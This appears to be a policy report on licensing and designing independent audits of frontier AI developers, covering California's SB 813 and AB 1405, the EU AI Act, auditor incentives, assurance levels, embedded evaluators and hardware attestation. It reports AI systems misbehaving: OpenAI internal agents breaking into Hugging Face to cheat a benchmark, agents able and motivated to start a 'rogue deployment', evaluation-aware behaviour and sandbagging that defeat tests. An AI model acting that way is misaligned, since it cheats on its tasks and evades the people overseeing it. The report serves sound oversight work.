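Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency writes the criteria and designates the auditors who meet them. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and whether the companies they assess could control their conclusions. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, and must consider grounds including false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

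No developer has to use an IVO. The incentive is a small advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning of this rule unclear. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Without that presumption, a bad certificate gives less protection to a careless developer, but developers also have less reason to seek certification.

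AB 1405 governs audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with California law on AI. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit must register with the same agency. Applicants must describe their services, methods and accreditations and pay a fee. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes no test of competence before registration, and the public register must state that a listing is not an endorsement. A hospital that finds A on the register learns A's name, methods and registration number, but not whether A is competent.

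The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors may not assess their own work or have ties to the developer that would impair their judgement, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as such a tie. They may not audit any subject for which they had material responsibility at the developer in the past 12 months, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. They may take a job there soon afterwards, since the final law left out a 12-month ban that was in an earlier version. Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following their own profession's independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. For other auditors, a violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. The agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations'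 *AB 1405* (2025).

On September 18 Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as May 1, 2027 for the IVO criteria, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and December 1, 2027 for the main work on the register. The order also convened a group of four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had helped devise the theory behind bodies like IVOs.

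The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and recommends making the voluntary scheme compulsory. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state would also revoke the licences of verifiers that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to developers itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of these proposals is law, but Newsom has drafted bills and wants legislators to pass them before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor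 Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

### Illinois, the European Union and Congress

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan. According to a Korea Times article by James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and so have an interest in the matter, an auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, and share no financial interest with the developer. No board licenses or disciplines the auditors.

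The Malackowskis doubt that anyone is ready to audit AI systems. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but have not yet built knowledge of AI models into their methods. Specialist laboratories know the models but do not conduct compliance audits, and many have research ties to the developers. Virginia may be the first state to plan a full licensing system. Its state commission must recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

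The European Union has long relied on private inspectors, known as notified bodies, for products such as lifts and medical devices. A national authority checks that an inspector is competent, designates it and notifies the European Commission. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this arrangement to AI, but only some systems need an outside inspection. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body must also check the device's AI. Makers of biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, need a notified body unless they have fully applied official European standards. Makers of the other high-risk systems on the Act's list, including software that screens job applicants, assess themselves. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models directly, without notified bodies.

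A notified body must not have helped design or sell the systems it assesses, and it normally has to carry liability insurance. But the maker usually chooses and pays its notified body. National authorities can suspend or withdraw a designation, and a notified body that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The rules for notified bodies took effect in August 2025, but the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems themselves to December 2027 for those on the list and August 2028 for regulated products.

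The United States has no federal equivalent. The proposed FRONTIER Act would write AI testing requirements into federal law, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, supports it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

### An auditor of auditors

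American accountants supervised themselves, mainly by reviewing one another's firms, until the frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with it. The board writes the auditing standards, and its inspectors re-examine a selection of finished audits. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. The board can fine a firm, bar an individual or withdraw a registration. Listed companies fund it through a levy based mainly on their market value, so it does not depend on auditors for its income. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its rules.

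Inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because inspectors choose some audits because they look risky. But registered firms carried out all of these audits, under detailed standards and in a profession more than a century old. AI auditors who are registered but not inspected, and whose standards are newer, can hardly be expected to do better.

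The board has had its own failures. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. China kept the board's inspectors out until 2022, although Chinese companies with Chinese auditors had been selling shares in New York for years. Other governments could likewise refuse access to a supervisor of AI auditors.

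Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho proposed an oversight board for AI auditors in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), and Brundage and colleagues also want a body that can withdraw accreditation. Such a board could re-examine every audit of the companies that build the most capable models because there are so few of them, whereas the PCAOB cannot do this for listed companies. Deciding what counts as a bad audit would be harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

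### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident. It licenses several private regulators, and every developer must buy regulation from one of them. Each private regulator devises its own rules and tests, inspects its clients and may have the power to punish them. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

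Hadfield and Clark argue that governments cannot hire enough experts or write rules quickly enough, whereas competing regulators would have a motive to invent better and cheaper methods. The nonprofit Fathom favours a milder version, in which developers who opted in would gain some protection from lawsuits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that bill.

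Both versions depend on the government being able to measure outcomes, which is hardest for rare disasters. Suppose the target is at most one catastrophe per thousand developer-years, and a lax private regulator lets the risk rise to one per hundred. If it oversees ten developers for five years, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.99^50, or about 60%. A regulator that allowed ten times the target risk would probably have no catastrophes on its record when its licence came up for renewal. The government would have to judge it by lesser incidents and by its methods, which would take some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let the government do without.

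### What delegation has produced elsewhere

Credit rating agencies had a position much like the one proposed for IVOs. They grade bonds by the risk of default. The SEC had recognised a handful of agencies, and their grades determined what many pension funds and banks could hold. Investors paid for the grades until about 1970, when the sellers of the bonds began paying instead. By the 2000s, a bank that packaged mortgages into bonds could go to a competitor if an agency refused to grade them AAA, the top grade. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had graded AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the crash for Congress.

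Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the rating agencies had no commercial reason to behave differently. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for leniency came years later and were too small to threaten any agency's survival. Standard & Poor's settled with the authorities for about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's for almost $0.9 billion in 2017, and both remain dominant. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a board that would assign an agency to each new bond of this kind, but the SEC never set one up.

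The Transparency Coalition takes the fate of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as evidence that a single case of fraud can destroy an audit firm. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, which gave the firm good reason to keep its client happy. After the fraud came out, Andersen's other clients left, and by the end of 2002 it had practically ceased to exist.

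But the SEC had already fined Andersen $7 million in 2001 over its audits of another company, Waste Management, and most of its clients stayed until Enron had collapsed and prosecutors were pursuing the firm. Andersen's collapse also reduced the big international firms from five to four, and Scholl notes that governments have since chosen not to let another fail. He contrasts Andersen with the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, who paid a fine of only $745,000. A supervisor with only three or four capable AI auditors would be similarly reluctant to close one, much as browser makers hesitated to act against Symantec.

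Europe's notified bodies had their own scandal over breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women received PIP implants. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced every one in advance, and never examined an implant or the purchase records. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The French regulator found the silicone in March 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or check business records, unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. Later that year the EU adopted new rules that require unannounced inspections at least every five years.

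An AI developer that knows when its auditor is coming, and which tests the auditor will run, can prepare in the same way.

### The Gujarat experiment

These cases suggest that auditors become lenient when their clients choose and pay them, but they don't prove it, because nobody knows how the same auditors would have behaved otherwise. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that provides the missing comparison. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required certain factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

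The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new arrangement and left the rest as they were. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also took readings at factories under the old arrangement. Auditors there reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it did not. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend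 on finding more honest people. Factories under the new arrangement cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

The result may not fully apply to AI. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeated readings. An engineer can check an auditor's pollution reading by measuring the chimney again. A supervisor can similarly check a benchmark score by rerunning the test, but cannot do this for an auditor's opinion that a safety team is able to stop a release. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could close them. California cannot close a developer over a bad audit, though the November report would let the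 state shut down a model in an emergency.

### The dispute over private auditors

Scholl expects licensed AI auditors to behave as the rating agencies did, because an auditor that demands more than the government's minimum loses clients to one that is quicker and cheaper. In some industries customers want strict audits, as the buyer of a building does because they want it to be safe from fire. But Scholl thinks some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient auditor, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from shopping around, but he thinks it would also end the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

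Gujarat's extra pay for accuracy suggests that a supervisor could reward accurate auditors by assigning more work to those whose findings are confirmed when someone repeats the audit. Auditors would then compete for the supervisor's approval instead of the developer's. Nobody has tried this with AI audits, and it would work only for findings that a second team can reproduce.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) makes a different criticism, that badly designed audits can protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Matt O'Shaughnessy, one of its authors, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB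 1405, believes that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Both could be right about different laws. A law that only requires an audit encourages a cursory one, but a law like Illinois's is harder to satisfy that way because it also covers what auditors may see and what developers must publish.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that private verifiers working to government standards could keep factual findings separate from political decisions. Scholl doubts this, pointing out that evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. California's November report says that licensing auditors to test for catastrophic risks would make it easier to examine other harms later.

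The Malackowskis cite two historical precedents in The Korea Times. Financial auditing became a regulated profession only after the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and electrical testing grew from a laboratory that an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894. But that laboratory's first sponsors were insurers, who wanted strict tests because they lost money when faulty wiring burned a building down. Developers who pay for their own audits have no comparable interest in strictness.

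### Payment, assignment, rotation, re-inspection and liability

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy institute, recommends that developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed this idea. California's experts propose a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, but the surcharge would fund a public computing programme, so developers would apparently still pay auditors directly. Payment is only part of the problem. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Bauer-Kahan has heard from evaluators who are careful about what they say because they want developers to give them access again. A common fund would not help these evaluators if developers still decided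 whom to admit.

It therefore makes sense for the supervisor to assign the auditor as well, and for the law to guarantee the auditor access. The supervisor could draw at random, but only from auditors licensed for the claim in question, because an expert in cybersecurity may know nothing about biological weapons. A developer could object only by showing a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio describes a letter in which more than 200 researchers and evaluators say they want developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. A lenient group would then risk having its report compared with a stricter one.

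Rotation rules limit how familiar an auditor and a client can become. American law makes the lead partner on an audit step down after five years but lets the firm stay, while the EU generally makes listed companies change firms after ten. AI auditors need time to learn a developer's systems, so changing them every year would waste much of what they know. A single, non-renewable term of about three years would give them that time and remove the temptation to please the developer to win another contract. California could also restore the 12-month ban on auditors taking a job with the developer afterwards, since rules on fees can't stop the hope of a job from making an auditor more lenient.

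Someone should also repeat a random part of each audit without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat. With AI this takes some preparation, because developers often replace their models. The developer would have to keep the exact weights the auditor tested, so that a second team can confirm the hash and rerun the tests. The auditor would have to keep its prompts, settings and raw results. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for at least ten years, but it does not require anyone to repeat the work.

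The right level of liability depends on the other choices. Let *V* be the future profit from keeping a developer as a client, and *q* the chance that a critical report loses that client. Let *p* be the chance that a supervisor catches a lenient report, and *L* the penalty. Leniency is profitable whenever *q* × *V* is greater than *p* × *L*. Suppose the client is worth $2 million, a critical report has a 50% chance of losing the client, and the supervisor catches one lenient report in five. The penalty must then exceed $5 million to deter a purely self-interested auditor. A fine like the one for FTX's accountants would be too small even if the supervisor caught every lenient report. A $5 million penalty might bankrupt a small nonprofit, so such groups would need insurance or the work would go to large firms. If the supervisor assigns and pays the auditor, a critical report costs the auditor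 little or nothing, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

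## Auditing a developer and its models

Even when an auditor is licensed and paid by a fair method, its signature is only as reliable as the work behind it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing the most capable AI systems. They proposed their own procedure, which borrows from financial auditing, aviation safety and penetration testing (where hired experts try to break into a client's computers).

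### From contract to conclusion

Auditor A first agrees a contract with the developer that sets the scope, meaning the systems and risks A will examine. Brundage and colleagues name four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm from people's relations with AI, such as emotional dependence. A company can honestly pass an audit if the scope leaves out its weak points, so A needs the right to widen the scope if it finds something unexpected. A should also write down its questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise it may choose a standard after learning which one the model meets.

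Next, A needs access. With black-box access, it sends prompts and reads the replies, as a customer does. Even black-box access should include versions that customers never see. A test of the public version shows only whether its safeguards held against A, but by testing a version without safeguards, A can learn what someone could obtain if they failed. With grey-box access, A can also study some of the model's internal workings and samples of the training records. With white-box access, it can examine everything, including the weights.

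A developer may fear leaks, particularly if the auditor also works for a competitor. A can reassure the developer by working on its premises or on laptops that it monitors. But the developer should not be able to watch the tests or keep the prompts, because it could train its next model to do well on them. These aims conflict, since software that monitors a laptop for leaks may also record the tests. As a partial safeguard, A can plant distinctive strings in its test files. If a later model can complete the strings, someone has probably trained it on the tests.

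A then reruns a sample of the developer's own tests, to check that the developer ran them as described and didn't report only the favourable results. It also runs private tests that the developer has never seen, and has experts attack the system without a script. It reads release checklists, incident reports and records of safety decisions, and asks staff how those decisions are made in practice. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Auditors primarily need access to people, he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

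Interviews are of little use if staff are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An auditor can't easily correct for that, because it never learns what those people would have said.

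Once A has drafted its report, the developer may correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, but may not negotiate the verdict. A reports what it examined, what it left out and why, how it reached its conclusion, and how confident it is. It also lists the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If the developer refused access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want A to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

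Outsiders may receive only a shortened report, with trade secrets removed. A's signed certificate could include a hash of the full report, so that a regulator who later obtains that report can confirm it is the one A signed. The certificate should also list the exclusions and conditions. Without them, the hospital from the earlier example can't tell whether a "pass" applies to the service it has bought.

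### Four errors of scope

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate audit of one part of a company can mislead people about the whole.

The auditor may examine the company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An audit of the public version of ChatGPT that month could have been entirely accurate and still given no warning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually tested the final version shortly before release, but this problem arose much earlier in development.

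A system can also change after the audit, or differ from the audited version from the start. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. For example, A might test a model that has no internet connection, and a month later the developer might let it browse the web and run code. The weights still have hash H and A's signature still verifies, but A never tested what customers now use. The same problem would arise if the developer sent some requests to a different model.

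Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model might refuse to explain a dangerous procedure but answer ten innocent-looking questions, in separate chats, that together reveal it. Groups of agents are even harder to assess. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, admitted to lacking good approaches for understanding what many agents are doing together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Assessing parts separately can also make a company look worse than it is, because strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

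Finally, a company might check every customer's identity and watch for abuse, but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded research server. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards that A tested. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

How much each error matters depends on the relying party. The hospital mainly needs to know that its own service works safely as a whole and hasn't changed since the audit. A regulator also has to worry about stolen weights and about internal systems that no customer uses, so it needs more than a certificate for one product.

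### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of the developer. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates below very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible already |
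| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems, safety documents, and staff in several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

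At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements on trust and looks for obvious faults in one system. It can discover that a model writes working attack code or that a basic safeguard fails. It will probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, a gap between written policy and daily practice, or a system that the company didn't mention. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of black-box tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

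An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and it uses statistical methods to check that the model it tests is the one in use, a problem discussed in a later section. It can detect negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore. It might report that it reproduced the company's tests of dangerous abilities and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure.

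But an AAL-2 auditor examines only a sample and assumes that the rest are similar. Suppose a developer has 40 internal systems, two of which lack proper safeguards, and the auditor picks ten at random. The chance of missing both is (30 × 29) / (40 × 39), or about 56%. The auditor would have to examine 31 of the 40 to bring that chance below 5%. This calculation assumes that the auditor has a complete list and picks from it at random. The auditor can't pick a system that the developer has left off the list, and a developer that can influence the choice can steer the auditor away from both bad systems.

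AAL-3 removes the sampling problem by putting everything in scope. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists, and reviews training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. Automated monitoring reports changes between reviews. Such an audit should catch most concealment. The auditors might conclude that they can see every major training run and that the company's records of computing use rule out a hidden one above an agreed size. A later section covers whether such records can be trusted. The auditors still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

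At AAL-4, auditors drop even those assumptions. Several independent teams inspect without notice, try to defeat their own monitoring, and offer rewards to employees who report stolen or unaccounted-for computing power. They might conclude that a company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They could still miss a cheating method nobody has thought of, or an unknown weakness in well-studied cryptography.

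### What outside evaluators did in 2026

Developers had reached AAL-1 by the time Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, which counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Fortune (2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside tests that AI companies already arrange. OpenAI, for instance, had outside groups test GPT-5 for deception, long-running autonomous work, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

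METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, which tests of public products leave out. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR says the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions unless the report notes otherwise.

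The four companies had volunteered for the study, so this unwelcome finding is some evidence that voluntary access doesn't guarantee a flattering report. METR's study seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered far more than one product, but its assessment window was only four weeks.

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had much less time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, and six in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Auditors can't read everything a modern AI company records, and for now the AI agents that could read it for them are unreliable.

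#### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its own risk staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. The two companies have since carried out the idea quite differently.

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data or exchanges with lawyers, and they generally can't see the models' design, which Anthropic fears could leak to competitors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent.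 Anthropic may remove only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

OpenAI announced four arrangements on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for behaviour that OpenAI did not intend in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will examine whether models try to subvert the people who oversee them, by testing four claims:

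- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This suits certification well because a relying party can see exactly which claim the evaluator accepted or rejected.

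Transluce, another nonprofit, will spend six weeks from early December studying whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

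The terms at OpenAI are tighter than those at Anthropic. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

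Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about that model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction is especially awkward because the public report will omit the kind of system that caused the Hugging Face break-in in July. Transluce can at least disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which will give readers some idea of how large the gaps are. Apollo has similar rights.

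Evaluators who work inside a company may also lose their independence. Chiodo expects them to make friends at staff drinks and then find criticism difficult. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Anthropic compares it to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. It also chose Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and that already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

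Money is probably not the main obstacle to deeper audits. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, and even the upper levels of audit would cost a few million dollars a year. On paper, METR's team at Anthropic appears to have at least the access that AAL-2 requires. The arrangement doesn't reach AAL-3, which calls for several auditors, white-box access to every model and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports. As of the end of November 2026, neither company's embedded evaluators appear to have published a result, and no developer seems to have completed an AAL-2 audit, which Brundage and colleagues had expected to be feasible by the middle of the year.

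### Models that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI safety tests proof against deception. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models' behaviour can depend on whether they show awareness of being evaluated. A model can acquire this tendency in training without anyone planning it, so an AI developer, unlike Volkswagen, may be innocent.

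In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones don't, so an auditor can't rely on the reasoning to reveal when a model has adapted to its audience.

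This weakens any certificate of good behaviour. Suppose, for example, that A runs 3,000 tests, drawn at random from the kinds of request the model receives in normal use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about one in 1,000. A can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. A service that answers ten million requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times daily.

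Suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well on those. Only 300 tests provide evidence about normal use, so the limit rises to one in 100, or 100,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, A has learned nothing about normal use, however many tests it runs. A usually doesn't know which case applies, so it can't simply correct the figure.

A bad audit result is stronger evidence than a good one. A model that produces working attack code during an audit can clearly do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, have needed a better prompt or have underperformed. A certificate should therefore report the test results, such as "no failures in 3,000 tests of model H with these settings", rather than promise that the model is safe. Even this wording is of little use to the hospital unless A also explains why it thinks the tests resembled normal use.

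Chiodo wants auditors to sample what models do when the models have no sign that anyone is watching, and embedded evaluators could do this with records of internal use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling won't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors seem to need both sampling and deliberate tests, since tests can explore dangers that have not yet occurred and records of real work can show whether the tests were realistic.

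An auditor can also test whether the developer would notice and stop bad behaviour by a model, which matters whether or not the model behaved well during the audit. METR has run one such stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, and the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on another.

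## Checking a hardware attestation step by step

An auditor's findings concern software it examined weeks or months ago, but the hospital in the earlier examples has to decide today whether to send patient records to a server in someone else's building. It can ask that server's processor for an attestation. Suppose the AI service runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the threat as a cloud operator who may tamper with memory, attach malicious devices or start the virtual machine from an altered image. The customer relies on this operator only to keep the machine running.

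### How a chip comes to vouch for software

The chip first needs a secret key that its maker has certified. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to provide one. The maker can generate keys outside the chips and copy one into each, but then anyone who reads the keys in the factory can later forge attestations. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own key and never release the private half. The maker must then ensure it certifies only the public keys of real chips, because an attacker who slipped another key into the batch would get a genuine certificate for it. eMudhra accidentally obtained certificates for the wrong keys in a similar way.

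The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) uses one key to identify the chip and another to sign reports. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, gives privacy as the reason, since outsiders could link all of a machine's activities if it used a single key everywhere. To get the reporting key certified, the machine's owner sends a certificate authority the key's public half and the maker's certificate for the identity key. The authority encrypts a secret challenge that only the holder of the identity key can decrypt. The TPM decrypts the challenge but releases it only if it also holds the reporting key, so a correct answer shows that both keys are in the same chip.

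The TPM will use the reporting key only on data that it has produced or checked. Its reports start with a fixed four-byte marker, and it will not sign outside data that starts with that marker. Otherwise an operator could write a false report in the right format and have the TPM sign it.

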